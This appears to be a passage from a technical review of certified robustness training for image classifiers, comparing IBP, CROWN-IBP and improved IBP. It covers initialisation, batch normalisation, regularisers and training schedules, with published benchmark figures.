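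Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the optimiser tightened the convex adversarial polytope's bounds in the easiest way, by shrinking the weights, which left the network with too little capacity. As they raised ε from 0 to 0.3 on a small MNIST network, the weights of one layer stayed small under the polytope method and began to shrink at about ε = 0.2, around when verified error began to rise. Under CROWN-IBP the weights kept growing. The two explanations are compatible, since the optimiser may end up with smaller weights when the loss is hard to optimise.

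IBP can work with loose bounds because training tightens them. Propagation tightness is the width of the exact output interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. In the two-neuron network, these widths are 0.4 and 0.7 for the margin, so the tightness is 0.57. For a chain of linear layers, the tightness is 1 only if all paths from a given input to a given output affect that output with the same sign, but the two paths from x₁ to the margin have opposite signs. Training can move the weights towards such agreement, but this leaves less freedom to fit the data.

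Measurements by Zhang and colleagues show how far this adaptation goes. During the ramp, the gap between the CROWN-IBP and IBP bounds shrank almost to nothing. A small CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP had a verified error at 8/255 of 73.34% when checked with IBP and 82.68% when checked with CROWN, although CROWN is much tighter than IBP on ordinary networks.

Small radii are an exception. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept the linear-relaxation bound to the end of training and reached a verified error of 46.03% on their largest network, compared with 53.68% for their best IBP run on any network. The intervals are narrower at this radius, and the benefit of a tighter bound evidently outweighs the harm done by a difficult loss.

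If the shape of the loss is the obstacle, smoothing it should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tests this idea by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to the weights. This average is smooth even where the original loss jumps. The paper uses two algorithms. PGPE estimates the direction of improvement from loss values alone, so it also works with relaxations that have no usable gradient. RGS uses gradients and is much more efficient. With tight relaxations, the two algorithms beat the leading methods on the same architecture in many settings, which is good evidence that the optimiser was the problem. However, they do not reduce the computation needed for training, since tight relaxations are slow to compute and smoothing adds loss evaluations.

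### The methods at equal budgets

The published epoch budgets come from training runs that differ in architecture, batch size and schedule as well as method. Shi and colleagues removed most of the other differences by training the same networks with three methods, for 70 and 160 epochs. In all the networks, every layer except the output was followed by batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and variance. CROWN-IBP used loss fusion.

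| Network and method | Clean error, 70 epochs | Verified error, 70 epochs | Clean error, 160 epochs | Verified error, 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, plain IBP | 58.72% | 69.88% | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| CNN-7, CROWN-IBP | 63.19% | 71.29% | 58.76% | 69.67% |
| CNN-7, improved IBP | 56.64% | 68.81% | 51.72% | 65.58% |
| Wide-ResNet, plain IBP | 58.85% | 69.77% | 54.31% | 67.45% |
| Wide-ResNet, CROWN-IBP | 62.76% | 71.82% | 60.39% | 70.07% |
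| Wide-ResNet, improved IBP | 56.74% | 68.71% | 51.95% | 65.91% |
| ResNeXt, plain IBP | 60.10% | 71.19% | 55.23% | 68.28% |
| ResNeXt, CROWN-IBP | 64.75% | 72.50% | 61.08% | 71.26% |
| ResNeXt, improved IBP | 59.33% | 70.62% | 53.68% | 66.91% |

The improved IBP of Shi and colleagues had the lowest clean and verified errors in every comparison. Its verified error was 0.6 to 1.5 points lower than that of plain IBP. Training for the extra 90 epochs made more difference than switching from plain to improved IBP, lowering verified error by 2.3 to 2.9 points for plain IBP and by 2.8 to 3.7 points for the improved method.

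CROWN-IBP came last throughout, although it was ahead of plain IBP in the long runs. After 2,000 epochs on a similar CNN-7, Xu and colleagues measured a verified error of 66.62% for CROWN-IBP with fusion and 69.56% for IBP. The reversal seems to be largely due to fusion. When Shi and colleagues turned it off, CROWN-IBP reached 66.93% in 160 epochs, which matches plain IBP and the 3,200-epoch result of Zhang and colleagues. On this evidence, there is little reason to use CROWN-IBP in either form for a short run at 8/255, since the fused version is less accurate than plain IBP and the unfused version needs more computation for the same result.

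### How much of the fall came from new techniques

Plain IBP with full batch normalisation reached a verified error of 67.01% in 160 epochs, 1.4 points lower than the 68.44% that Gowal and colleagues reported for 3,200. The new initialisation and regularisers of Shi and colleagues account only for the further drop to 65.58%. If verified error falls steadily between 70 and 160 epochs, their method would match the 160-epoch result of plain IBP after about 120. By this rough estimate, the new techniques save a quarter of the epochs, a small part of the twentyfold reduction from 3,200 to 160.

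Batch normalisation explains some of the rest, but long schedules brought little visible benefit even when it was applied only after the convolutional layers. With that placement, Xu and colleagues trained a CNN-7 with plain IBP for 2,000 epochs and reached a verified error of 69.56%, while Shi and colleagues averaged 69.21% in 160 epochs. The two set-ups also differed in batch size and learning-rate schedule.

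There were earlier signs of this. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized networks with IBP for 200 epochs, and the best had a verified error of 72.18%. A medium-sized network that they trained for 3,200 epochs with the same weighting of the losses had a verified error of 72.60%. The comparison is loose because it sets the best of several architectures against just one.

The old schedules also used larger batches, so their epoch counts overstate how much longer they were in weight updates. Gowal and colleagues used batches of 1,600 images, which gives about 31 updates per epoch and about 100,000 in the full run. Shi and colleagues used batches of 128, which gives about 391 updates per epoch and 62,500 in all. The number of epochs fell by a factor of 20, but the number of updates by a factor of only 1.6. The shorter schedule still saves computation, because an epoch processes the same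 number of images whatever the batch size.

Smaller batches alone do not make up for training for fewer epochs. Gowal and colleagues also offered a shorter setting of 350 epochs with batches of 50, or 350,000 updates. Boopathy and colleagues report that its certified accuracy was 28.30%, compared with 32.04% for the 3,200-epoch run. The extra adversarial loss may explain part of the gap.

The pattern was the same on TinyImageNet. Plain IBP with full batch normalisation had a verified error of 82.84% after 80 epochs, lower than the 84.14% that Xu and colleagues reached in 800 epochs. The new techniques lowered the error by only another half a percentage point.

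## Shortening the radius ramp: initialisation, batch normalisation and two regularisers

Shi and colleagues attribute the long ramps of early interval training methods to two problems. At the start of training, the intervals widen so much from layer to layer that the bounds on the output are too loose to guide the optimiser. As training continues, it also makes most ReLU neurons output zero whatever the perturbation, and a shorter ramp makes this worse. To address these problems, they use a new rule for drawing the initial weights, batch normalisation after every hidden layer, and two regularisers, which are extra loss terms that fade out by the end of the ramp.

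### How fast the intervals widen

Let n be the number of inputs that each neuron in a layer receives. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels, for example, has n = 576. Interval propagation multiplies each of the n input widths by the absolute value of a weight and adds up the results. If the initial weights are independent of each other, the average width coming out of the layer is

n × E|W| × the average width going in,

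where E|W| is the mean absolute value of a weight.

The ReLU between two layers halves the average interval width. Initial weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the interval [−0.1, 0.3] is as likely to occur as its mirror image, [−0.3, 0.1]. The ReLU cuts the first to [0, 0.3] and the second to [0, 0.1]. The remaining widths add up to the original 0.4, so their average is half of it. The average also halves for an interval entirely above zero, which passes through unchanged while its mirror image is reduced to zero width.

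From one layer to the next, the average width before the ReLU therefore grows by a factor of

(n/2) · E|W|.

Xavier initialisation, in the default form that Shi and colleagues take from PyTorch, draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, so the mean absolute weight is 1/(2√n) and the growth factor is √n/4. In the hidden fully connected layer of their seven-layer network, CNN-7, n is 32,768, so the intervals become 45.25 times as wide.

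### An initialisation that keeps the width constant

If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their mean absolute value is σ√(2/π). Setting the growth factor to 1 gives

(n/2) · σ√(2/π) = 1, so σ = √(2π)/n.

This is the IBP initialisation. For n = 576 it gives σ = 0.0044, about a fifth of the standard deviation under Xavier initialisation. Shi and colleagues checked the growth factors by averaging 100 random draws for each layer size in CNN-7.

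| Initialisation | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier (uniform) | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Orthogonal | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming (uniform) | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
| IBP initialisation | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gowal and colleagues had used orthogonal initialisation. Kaiming initialisation, a standard choice for ordinary ReLU networks, has the largest growth. After 160 epochs of plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its verified error was 68.07%, compared with 67.01% for Xavier.

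The factors multiply through the network. Shi and colleagues use as an example an untrained network of three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, whose values of n are 27, 576, 576 and 43,264. The table below applies the formula to this network at ε = 8/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1, so the input intervals are 16/255, or 0.063, wide. No ReLU comes before the first layer, so its growth is twice what the formula gives.

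| Layer | n | Growth, Xavier | Width, Xavier | Growth, IBP initialisation | Width, IBP initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | – | 0.063 | – | 0.063 |
| First convolution | 27 | 2.6 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Second convolution | 576 | 6 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Third convolution | 576 | 6 | 5.9 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Fully connected | 43,264 | 52 | 305 | 1 | 0.125 |

With Xavier weights, the last intervals are about 305 wide, although the neurons' actual values are typically below 1. Nearly every interval therefore contains zero.

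These widths are proportional to ε, which is why a ramp helps. With Xavier weights, ε would have to be about 2,400 times smaller to make the last intervals as narrow as the IBP initialisation makes them. A slow ramp starts at such tiny radii and gives the weights time to adapt as ε rises. Shi and colleagues describe it as a compute-intensive way to find a better initialisation.

### What rescaling the weights cannot fix

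A drawback of the IBP initialisation is that its smaller weights also shrink the network's ordinary signal. In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies the variance of the neurons' values by (n/2)σ². With σ = √(2π)/n, this factor is π/n, so the typical size of a value is multiplied by √(π/n). At n = 576 that is 0.074, so the signal shrinks almost fourteenfold at every layer while the intervals keep their width.

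Kaiming initialisation with normally distributed weights instead keeps the signal constant, and the intervals grow by a factor of √(n/π), or 13.5 at n = 576. In both cases, the intervals become 13.5 times wider relative to the signal. Multiplying the weights by a constant changes the interval and the signal by the same factor, so no choice of σ can improve this ratio.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) shows that rescaling the weights does not change propagation tightness, the ratio of exact to IBP interval width. The IBP initialisation therefore narrows the intervals without making them tighter relative to the exact ones. For two linear layers with random normal weights and d neurons between them, the ratio of the expected widths is about √(π/(2d)). With 500 neurons it is 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times too wide. The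 ratio falls exponentially as layers are added.

IBP becomes more accurate only if training changes the pattern of the weights. Mao, Müller and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.977 in a four-layer CIFAR-10 network after IBP training at 8/255, compared with 0.007 in the same architecture trained against PGD attacks. A good initialisation can prevent the extremely wide bounds of the first epochs, but most of this change in the weights still has to happen during training.

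### Why interval training switches neurons off

For a given input and radius, a ReLU neuron is active if its whole interval lies above zero, inactive if it lies below zero, and unstable if it contains zero. An active neuron passes its full interval to the next layer, while an inactive neuron outputs exactly 0 and so adds nothing to the interval widths in later layers. The optimiser can therefore reduce the interval loss by pushing neurons below zero.

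For example, in the two-neuron network from the first section, IBP bounded h₂ between −0.1 and 0.3 and could not certify the prediction because its lower bound on the margin was −0.1. Lowering the bias of h₂ by 0.3 moves its interval to [−0.4, 0], so z₂ is always 0. The margin becomes z₁ − 0.7, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so IBP certifies the prediction.

The drawback is that the scores now depend only on the sum x₁ + x₂ for this input and every other input where x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.1. The network therefore gives the same scores to any two such images with the same sum, even if they differ in x₁ − x₂.

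A neuron that is inactive for every training image contributes nothing to the network, and it is unlikely to recover because a ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative. A network with many such neurons has less capacity than its size suggests. Shi and colleagues found that without batch normalisation, 90.6% of the neurons in a CNN-7 were inactive and 7.4% were active after 160 epochs, even with the new initialisation and both regularisers.

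Results with CROWN-IBP provide some support for this explanation. Its linear relaxation is exact for both active and inactive neurons, so it should favour inactivity less. Shi and colleagues found that about 19% of neurons were active under CROWN-IBP without any regulariser. Adding the new initialisation or the regularisers to CROWN-IBP made no significant difference to its verified error, as expected if they mainly correct faults of plain IBP.

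Inactive neurons are not always harmful. *CTBENCH* measured the share of neurons that unaltered MNIST images activate. At ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP activated fewer neurons than IBP but had higher clean accuracy (99.18% against 98.87%) and certified accuracy (98.37% against 98.26%). At ε = 0.3, where IBP loses more clean accuracy, MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than IBP. A network may need only a small share of its neurons for an easy task, so the number of inactive neurons alone is a poor measure of its quality. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, every certified method tested still activated few neurons.

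### Batch normalisation after every hidden layer

Batch normalisation replaces each neuron's value h with

a(h − μ)/s + b,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of h over the current batch, and a and b are numbers that the network learns. In interval training, the same formula applies to both ends of the interval. Shi and colleagues compute μ and s from unaltered images.

Subtracting the mean moves the intervals towards zero, so they are divided more evenly on either side of it. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the signal's scale steady. To separate the two effects, Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 at 8/255 for 160 epochs with each operation alone, keeping the new initialisation and both regularisers.

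| Batch normalisation | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 90.6% | 57.36% | 69.91% |
| Subtracting the mean only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 55.36% | 68.07% |
| Dividing by the standard deviation only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 54.41% | 67.78% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Both operations helped, and division helped slightly more. Shi and colleagues have no firm explanation for division's effect on neuron inactivity. They suggest that division makes the loss easier to optimise, so there is less need to lower it by switching neurons off.

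Most of the benefit comes from batch-normalising the hidden fully connected layer, which Xu and colleagues had not done. Under plain IBP for 160 epochs, normalising only the convolutions lowered the verified error by 0.22 points, and also normalising the fully connected layer lowered it by another 2.20 points.

### The two regularisers

The initialisation controls the widths only before the first update, so Shi and colleagues add a bound-tightness regulariser to restrain them during the ramp. Let D₀ be the average width of the input intervals in a batch, Dᵢ the average width before the ReLU in hidden layer i, and m the number of hidden layers. The regulariser is

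L_tightness = (1/(τm)) · Σ max(0, τ − D₀/Dᵢ),

where the sum runs over the hidden layers. The tolerance τ sets how much widening is free of charge. Shi and colleagues use τ = 0.5, so a layer incurs a penalty only when its intervals are more than twice as wide as the input's.

In the four-layer example above, the widths under Xavier initialisation are 2.6, 15.6, 94 and 4,860 times the input width. Their terms in the sum are 0.115, 0.436, 0.489 and 0.500, and the regulariser is 0.77 out of a maximum of 1. Under the IBP initialisation, the width at every layer is exactly twice the input width, so the regulariser is 0.

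The formula also shows why the initialisation and this regulariser work well together. When a layer's intervals are thousands of times too wide, D₀/Dᵢ is almost 0 and making the intervals 10% narrower hardly changes the penalty, so the gradient is useful only once the widths are much closer to the target. In Shi and colleagues' training curves, the regulariser's value fell faster in the early epochs when they also used the IBP initialisation.

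The ReLU-balance regulariser compares the active and inactive neurons in each layer. Let c be the centre of a neuron's interval. Two ratios describe the balance:

α = (sum of c over active neurons) / (−sum of c over inactive neurons)

β = (sum of (c − c̄)² over active neurons) / (sum of (c − c̄)² over inactive neurons),

where c̄ is the average centre in the whole layer. The first ratio compares how much the two groups contribute to the layer's mean, and the second how much they contribute to its variance. The regulariser is

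L_relu = (1/(τm)) · Σ [max(0, τ − min(α, 1/α)) + max(0, τ − min(β, 1/β))].

With τ = 0.5, the penalty is zero while both ratios lie between 0.5 and 2. The term applies only to layers with at least one active and one inactive neuron, since the ratios have no meaning otherwise.

Suppose a layer has one active neuron with centre 0.6 and nine inactive neurons with centre −0.4. Then α is 0.6/3.6 = 0.17. The average centre is −0.3, so β is 0.81/0.09 = 9. Both ratios are outside the tolerated range, and they add 0.33 and 0.39 to the sum. A few strongly active neurons can balance many weakly inactive ones, so the regulariser does not require equal numbers of each. This is consistent with 76% of neurons remaining inactive after training with all the changes.

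The complete loss during the ramp is

L = L_IBP + λ(L_tightness + L_relu), with λ = λ₀(1 − ε/ε_target),

where L_IBP is the cross-entropy loss computed from the interval bounds. The weight λ starts at λ₀, has halved when ε is halfway to its target, and reaches 0 at the end of the ramp. The final phase therefore uses the interval loss alone.

Shi and colleagues set λ₀ to 0.5 for all their main MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs and to 0.1 for TinyImageNet. Results are fairly insensitive to this choice. In 160-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, verified error averaged 66.44% with λ₀ = 0.1, 65.58% with 0.5, 65.42% with 1 and 66.91% with 2. The worst of these is about the same as plain IBP's 67.01%.

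### What each change contributed

Shi and colleagues tested combinations of the changes on CNN-7 at 8/255, using the 70-epoch (1+20+49) and 160-epoch (1+80+79) schedules. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of five runs, in per cent. "Full" batch normalisation covers every hidden layer.

| Changes | Verified error, 70 epochs | Verified error, 160 epochs | Clean error, 70 epochs | Clean error, 160 epochs |
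|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.18 ± 0.18 | 69.43 ± 0.28 | 59.33 ± 0.70 | 57.08 ± 0.29 |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 71.12 ± 0.42 | 69.21 ± 0.30 | 61.95 ± 0.80 | 57.21 ± 0.65 |
| Full batch normalisation | 69.88 ± 0.10 | 67.01 ± 0.29 | 58.72 ± 0.27 | 53.80 ± 0.71 |
| Full, with IBP initialisation | 69.60 ± 0.35 | 67.63 ± 0.34 | 58.93 ± 0.29 | 54.59 ± 0.64 |
| Full, with IBP initialisation and tightness regulariser | 68.96 ± 0.49 | 66.74 ± 0.20 | 56.76 ± 0.38 | 53.08 ± 0.26 |
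| Full, with IBP initialisation and balance regulariser | 69.38 ± 0.23 | 66.46 ± 0.44 | 58.49 ± 0.42 | 53.29 ± 0.76 |
| Full, with both regularisers but Xavier initialisation | 69.29 ± 0.28 | 66.34 ± 0.38 | 58.79 ± 0.40 | 52.45 ± 0.34 |
| Everything | 68.81 ± 0.24 | 65.58 ± 0.32 | 56.64 ± 0.48 | 51.72 ± 0.40 |

At 160 epochs, all the changes together lowered verified error by 3.85 points, including 2.42 from full batch normalisation. At 70 epochs, they lowered it by only 1.37 points, including 0.30 from batch normalisation.

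The changes also reduced clean error, by 5.4 points at 160 epochs and 2.7 at 70, whereas many settings in certified training raise certified accuracy but lower clean accuracy.

Without the two regularisers, the IBP initialisation did not help. Added to full batch normalisation, it raised verified error by 0.62 points at 160 epochs, more than the variation between runs would easily explain. At 70 epochs it lowered the error by 0.28 points, which could be chance. With both regularisers, it lowered verified error by 0.76 points at 160 epochs and 0.48 at 70.

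Shi and colleagues give two reasons. First, the smaller weights weaken the ordinary signal, which may harm the early part of the ramp, when ε is tiny and training is close to ordinary training. Second, the initialisation brings little benefit at that stage because the intervals are narrow anyway, and by the time ε is large the weights have moved away from their initial values. The tightness regulariser keeps acting on the interval widths as ε rises, so it can preserve what the initialisation achieved. The first reason is less convincing for these runs, since batch normalisation was already restoring the scale of the signal after every hidden layer.

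The initialisation and two regularisers depend in turn on batch normalisation. Without it, a network trained with all three had a verified error of 69.91% after 160 epochs, no better than plain IBP's 69.43%. Shi and colleagues explain that the optimiser can then reduce the tightness regulariser's penalty by shrinking the network's outputs, which narrows the intervals without making the predictions more robust.

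The tightness regulariser reduced verified error more than the balance regulariser in the short runs, but less in the long ones. Added to the network with full batch normalisation and the IBP initialisation, the tightness regulariser lowered verified error by 0.64 points at 70 epochs and the balance regulariser by 0.22. At 160 epochs, the tightness regulariser lowered it by 0.89 points and the balance regulariser by 1.17.

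These results are better evidence that the initialisation and regularisers improve the network at any ramp length than that they allow a shorter ramp. They lowered verified error by 1.07 points with a 20-epoch ramp and by 1.43 points with an 80-epoch ramp. If they mainly replaced a long ramp, the reduction should be larger with the short one. The two schedules also differ in the length of the final phase, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ramp.

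The initialisation and regularisers also lowered verified error at other radii. On CIFAR-10, in single runs with the 1+80+79 schedule, it fell from 48.75% to 47.15% at 2/255 and from 76.36% to 75.52% at 16/255. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, with five runs of 70 epochs each, it fell from 12.03% to 11.03%.

### The extra cost and the limits

Computing the regularisers slows each epoch of the clean phase and ramp. On CIFAR-10, this adds 9 to 13% to the total time of a 160-epoch run, depending on the architecture. On TinyImageNet it adds only 3 to 7%, because Shi and colleagues timed a schedule in which the ramp takes 10 of the 80 epochs. By the earlier rough estimate, the improved method matches 160 epochs of plain IBP in about 120, or 25% fewer. With the overhead included, a 1+60+59 schedule on CNN-7 would save about 18% of the training time.

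The IBP initialisation is derived for a network without batch normalisation, yet the method works best with it. The initialisation makes the standard deviation of the signal small, and batch normalisation divides by that standard deviation, which widens the intervals again. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same constant changes the interval width and the standard deviation together, so batch normalisation largely cancels the constant.

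Shi and colleagues acknowledged this limit and measured how much of the benefit survives in a CNN-7 with full batch normalisation. They took the logarithm of the ratio of the last layer's average width to the input's. In the first epoch it was 16.29 with Xavier initialisation and 11.56 with the IBP initialisation. By the fourth epoch the values were 11.90 and 11.24. The IBP initialisation initially reduces the widening, but most of this advantage is gone within a few epochs. Neither network comes close to the constant width of the theory, which would give a logarithm near 0.

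The changes should matter more in deeper networks, where the intervals have more layers over which to widen. On TinyImageNet, with a 1+20+59 schedule, they lowered verified error from 87.10% to 85.78% for the deeper ResNeXt, but only from 82.84% to 82.36% for CNN-7. These are single runs, but the difference between the two reductions was similar with a shorter ramp. ResNeXt's verified error was still 3.4 points higher than CNN-7's.

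ResNeXt also has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. This also adds their interval widths, so the growth factor is 2 even with the IBP initialisation. Shi and colleagues suggest halving the weights that follow each such connection to correct this.

The initialisation cannot fully remove the disadvantage of depth. When Mao, Müller and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at 7 layers and then fell, although a deeper network ought to fit its training data at least as well. Widening a 7-layer network kept improving certified training accuracy, with diminishing returns. This agrees with their theory, in which the accuracy of the intervals at initialisation falls exponentially with depth but only with the square root of width.

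### What later methods kept

All three kinds of change became standard. Every interval-based method in the *CTBENCH* comparison, including SABR and MTL-IBP, uses the IBP initialisation, full batch normalisation and the regularisers. Mao and colleagues set the regulariser weight to 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as Shi and colleagues did, and to 0.2 on TinyImageNet.

Kaulen and colleagues also use all three, but search over regulariser weights from 0 to 1. Most of the 35 configurations they list have a weight well above 0, with values between 0.3 and 0.9 for SABR and MTL-IBP. The weight is 0 in only two, CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and plain IBP on TinyImageNet. Each has the highest clean accuracy on its method's front, which suggests that the regularisers may be unnecessary when clean accuracy has priority. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP achieved better trade-offs with a lower weight than earlier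 work had used, which is consistent with the experiments of Shi and colleagues, where the regularisers had little effect on CROWN-IBP.

The search always used the IBP initialisation, so it cannot show whether current methods still need it. The best way to compute the batch statistics is also unsettled. Shi and colleagues use unaltered images, as do Mao and colleagues during training. The original version of MTL-IBP, however, uses attacked images when it computes the interval bounds. Kaulen and colleagues use unaltered images for IBP and CROWN-IBP. For MTL-IBP and SABR, they follow the original MTL-IBP, although SABR originally used unaltered images. They note that it is unclear whether the choice makes a decisive difference.

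## Setting the schedule and recognising one that is too short

After choosing a network and a training method, one still has to decide how long the clean phase, the ramp and the final phase should last, when to cut the learning rate, how heavily to weight the clean loss, and which radius to train at. Few experiments vary one of these settings alone. Most of the evidence comes from schedules that Shi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues fixed in advance, and from the search by Kaulen and colleagues, which varied all of these settings but kept the total number of epochs constant.

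### The clean phase

The usual clean phase is one epoch on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and none on MNIST. Kaulen and colleagues allowed up to five epochs. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, all three MTL-IBP configurations they list use four or five. Kaulen and colleagues attribute part of MTL-IBP's improvement over earlier results to the longer clean phase. The pattern is less clear at 8/255, where four of the 12 listed configurations have no clean phase and the other eight have one of two to five epochs.

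A few clean epochs are a small part of a 160-epoch run, so they are worth including in a hyperparameter search. No published experiment isolates their effect, and without one there is no strong reason to use anything other than a single clean epoch.

### The length and shape of the ramp

The most direct test of ramp length is on TinyImageNet at 1/255. Shi and colleagues trained three networks for 80 epochs, with a ramp of either 10 or 20 epochs and the remaining epochs in the final phase. The table shows single runs of their improved IBP method.

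| Network | Verified error, 10-epoch ramp | Verified error, 20-epoch ramp | Clean error, 10-epoch ramp | Clean error, 20-epoch ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 82.45% | 82.36% | 75.20% | 74.29% |
| Wide-ResNet | 82.49% | 82.75% | 74.90% | 74.59% |
| ResNeXt | 85.77% | 85.78% | 80.20% | 78.91% |

The longer ramp barely changed verified error but lowered clean error by 0.3 to 1.3 points. Plain IBP behaved the same way. CROWN-IBP was more erratic. The longer ramp lowered its verified error from 89.11% to 86.43% on ResNeXt but raised it from 82.81% to 83.35% on CNN-7.

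Halving the ramp saves little time, because the total stays at 80 epochs. For CNN-7, it removes the regularisers' overhead from ten epochs, which shortens the run by about 2%. The result also may not carry over to CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the radius is eight times as large.

Kaulen and colleagues list much longer ramps for their best trade-offs. Their search allowed any length from 10 epochs to three quarters of the run.

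| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 (160 epochs in all) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (260 epochs) | TinyImageNet, 1/255 (160 epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67–89 | 129–163 | 51–80 |
| CROWN-IBP | 54–74 | 111–162 | 59–65 |
| SABR | 104–108 | 102–147 | 25–44 |
| MTL-IBP | 74–83 | 111–160 | 86–87 |

At 8/255, the ramp takes between 39% and 63% of the run. For SABR, longer ramps than in earlier work gave better results on CIFAR-10, and shorter ones gave better results on TinyImageNet. These figures show how to divide a long run, but they are weak evidence about how long the ramp should be in a short run, since a longer ramp never added epochs to the total.

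Early work raised ε linearly. Shi and colleagues use a smoothed schedule that rises exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that, which keeps ε small while the intervals are hardest to control. Kaulen and colleagues use the same shape and report better results than with a linear ramp.

The smoothed curve starts slowly, so it has to rise faster later, and a shorter ramp makes that rise steeper. With a target of 8/255, a straight line would reach 2/255 after a quarter of the ramp. The smoothed curve is still below that, so it has to rise by at least 6/255 over the remaining three quarters. That is an average of at least 0.1/255 per epoch in an 80-epoch ramp and at least 0.4/255 in a 20-epoch ramp.

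### The final phase and the learning rate

The schedules of Mao and colleagues are a convenient reference because they apply to every interval-based method in *CTBENCH*. Each time these schedules lower the learning rate, they divide it by five.

| Benchmark | Clean + ramp + final | Total epochs | Learning-rate cuts after epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 and 0.3 | 0+20+50 | 70 | 50 and 60 |
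| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1+80+79 | 160 | 120 and 140 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1+120+119 | 240 | 200 and 220 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1+80+79 | 160 | 120 and 140 |

The paper prints 8/255 beside both CIFAR-10 ramps, but the 80-epoch ramp evidently belongs to 2/255.

The learning rate stays constant until the ramp ends so that the weights can keep adapting as the intervals widen. The 240-epoch schedule has 40 more epochs of ramp than the 160-epoch schedule, and 40 more at the full radius before the first learning-rate cut. Both schedules end with 40 epochs at reduced learning rates.

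Kaulen and colleagues also allowed learning rate cuts only after the ramp. In their three listed IBP configurations at 8/255, the first cut comes 48 to 65 epochs after the ramp and the second 18 to 33 epochs later. Each cut divides the learning rate by between 7 and 15, which is more than usual. In the MTL-IBP configuration with the highest certified accuracy, the second cut would fall after epoch 260, so the run has only one. The timing of the second cut therefore seems unlikely to be critical, although nobody has tested it separately.

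### The clean loss and the training radius

Many schedules mix the clean loss with the interval loss:

loss = κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × interval loss.

In the original IBP training, κ starts at 1 and falls during the ramp. Shi and colleagues instead used κ = 0 throughout. Mao and colleagues tried constant values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and chose 0 for plain IBP on every benchmark.

Kaulen and colleagues found that the transition should not have been dropped. In their analysis, κ was among the most influential settings for both IBP and CROWN-IBP on every benchmark. The table shows the IBP configurations they list for CIFAR-10. They define the final κ as a fraction of the initial κ, and the table gives the product of the two.

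| Test radius | κ over the ramp | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.98 to 0.89 | 2.5/255 | 75.26% | 54.29% |
| 2/255 | 0.77 to 0.51 | 2.1/255 | 71.40% | 55.54% |
| 2/255 | 0.26 to 0.18 | 2.0/255 | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| 8/255 | 0.96 to 0.72 | 8.1/255 | 62.20% | 28.33% |
| 8/255 | 0.70 to 0.50 | 8.0/255 | 56.87% | 32.83% |
| 8/255 | 0.71 to 0.46 | 11.7/255 | 50.98% | 35.35% |

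At 8/255, even the network with the highest certified accuracy was trained with nearly half the weight on the clean loss until the end. A training radius almost one and a half times the test radius compensated for this. With κ = 0 and a training radius of 8/255, Mao and colleagues reached almost the same certified accuracy, 35.28%, but their clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Some of that difference may be due to the optimistic bias of the search.

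A larger training radius helps only in some settings. Shi and colleagues tried training at 1.1 times the test radius on CIFAR-10, as earlier papers had done, and saw little improvement. On MNIST, they trained at 0.2 for a test radius of 0.1 and at 0.4 for a test radius of 0.3 to reduce overfitting. All these experiments used κ = 0. The search results suggest tuning κ and the training radius together, since raising κ makes training more lenient and raising the radius makes it stricter.

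### Why schedules grew longer again after 2021

Later papers replaced the standard 160-epoch schedule at 8/255 with longer ones. The 2024 paper that introduced MTL-IBP used 260 epochs, Kaulen and colleagues did the same, and Mao and colleagues used 240 to save computation. On TinyImageNet, the total rose from 80 to 160. Reusing a schedule makes results easier to compare, but neither Kaulen's group nor Mao's tested whether the extra epochs were necessary.

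Plain IBP at 8/255 allows a fairly well-controlled estimate of the effect of longer training, because Shi et al. and Mao et al. trained the same type of network with the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size, regulariser weight and training radius. Average certified accuracy was 34.42% after 160 epochs and 34.99% after 240, and clean accuracy rose from 48.28% to 48.74%.

Even this gain of 0.57 points is not all due to longer training. Shi and colleagues certified with IBP alone, while Mao and colleagues also ran the complete verifier MN-BaB. A stronger solver certified an extra 0.48% of the images when Gowal and colleagues applied it to their own network at this radius. If MN-BaB helped by a similar amount, the 80 extra epochs and all changes to the code would together account for only about a tenth of a point. By comparison, going from 70 to 160 epochs raised certified accuracy by 3.2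 points.

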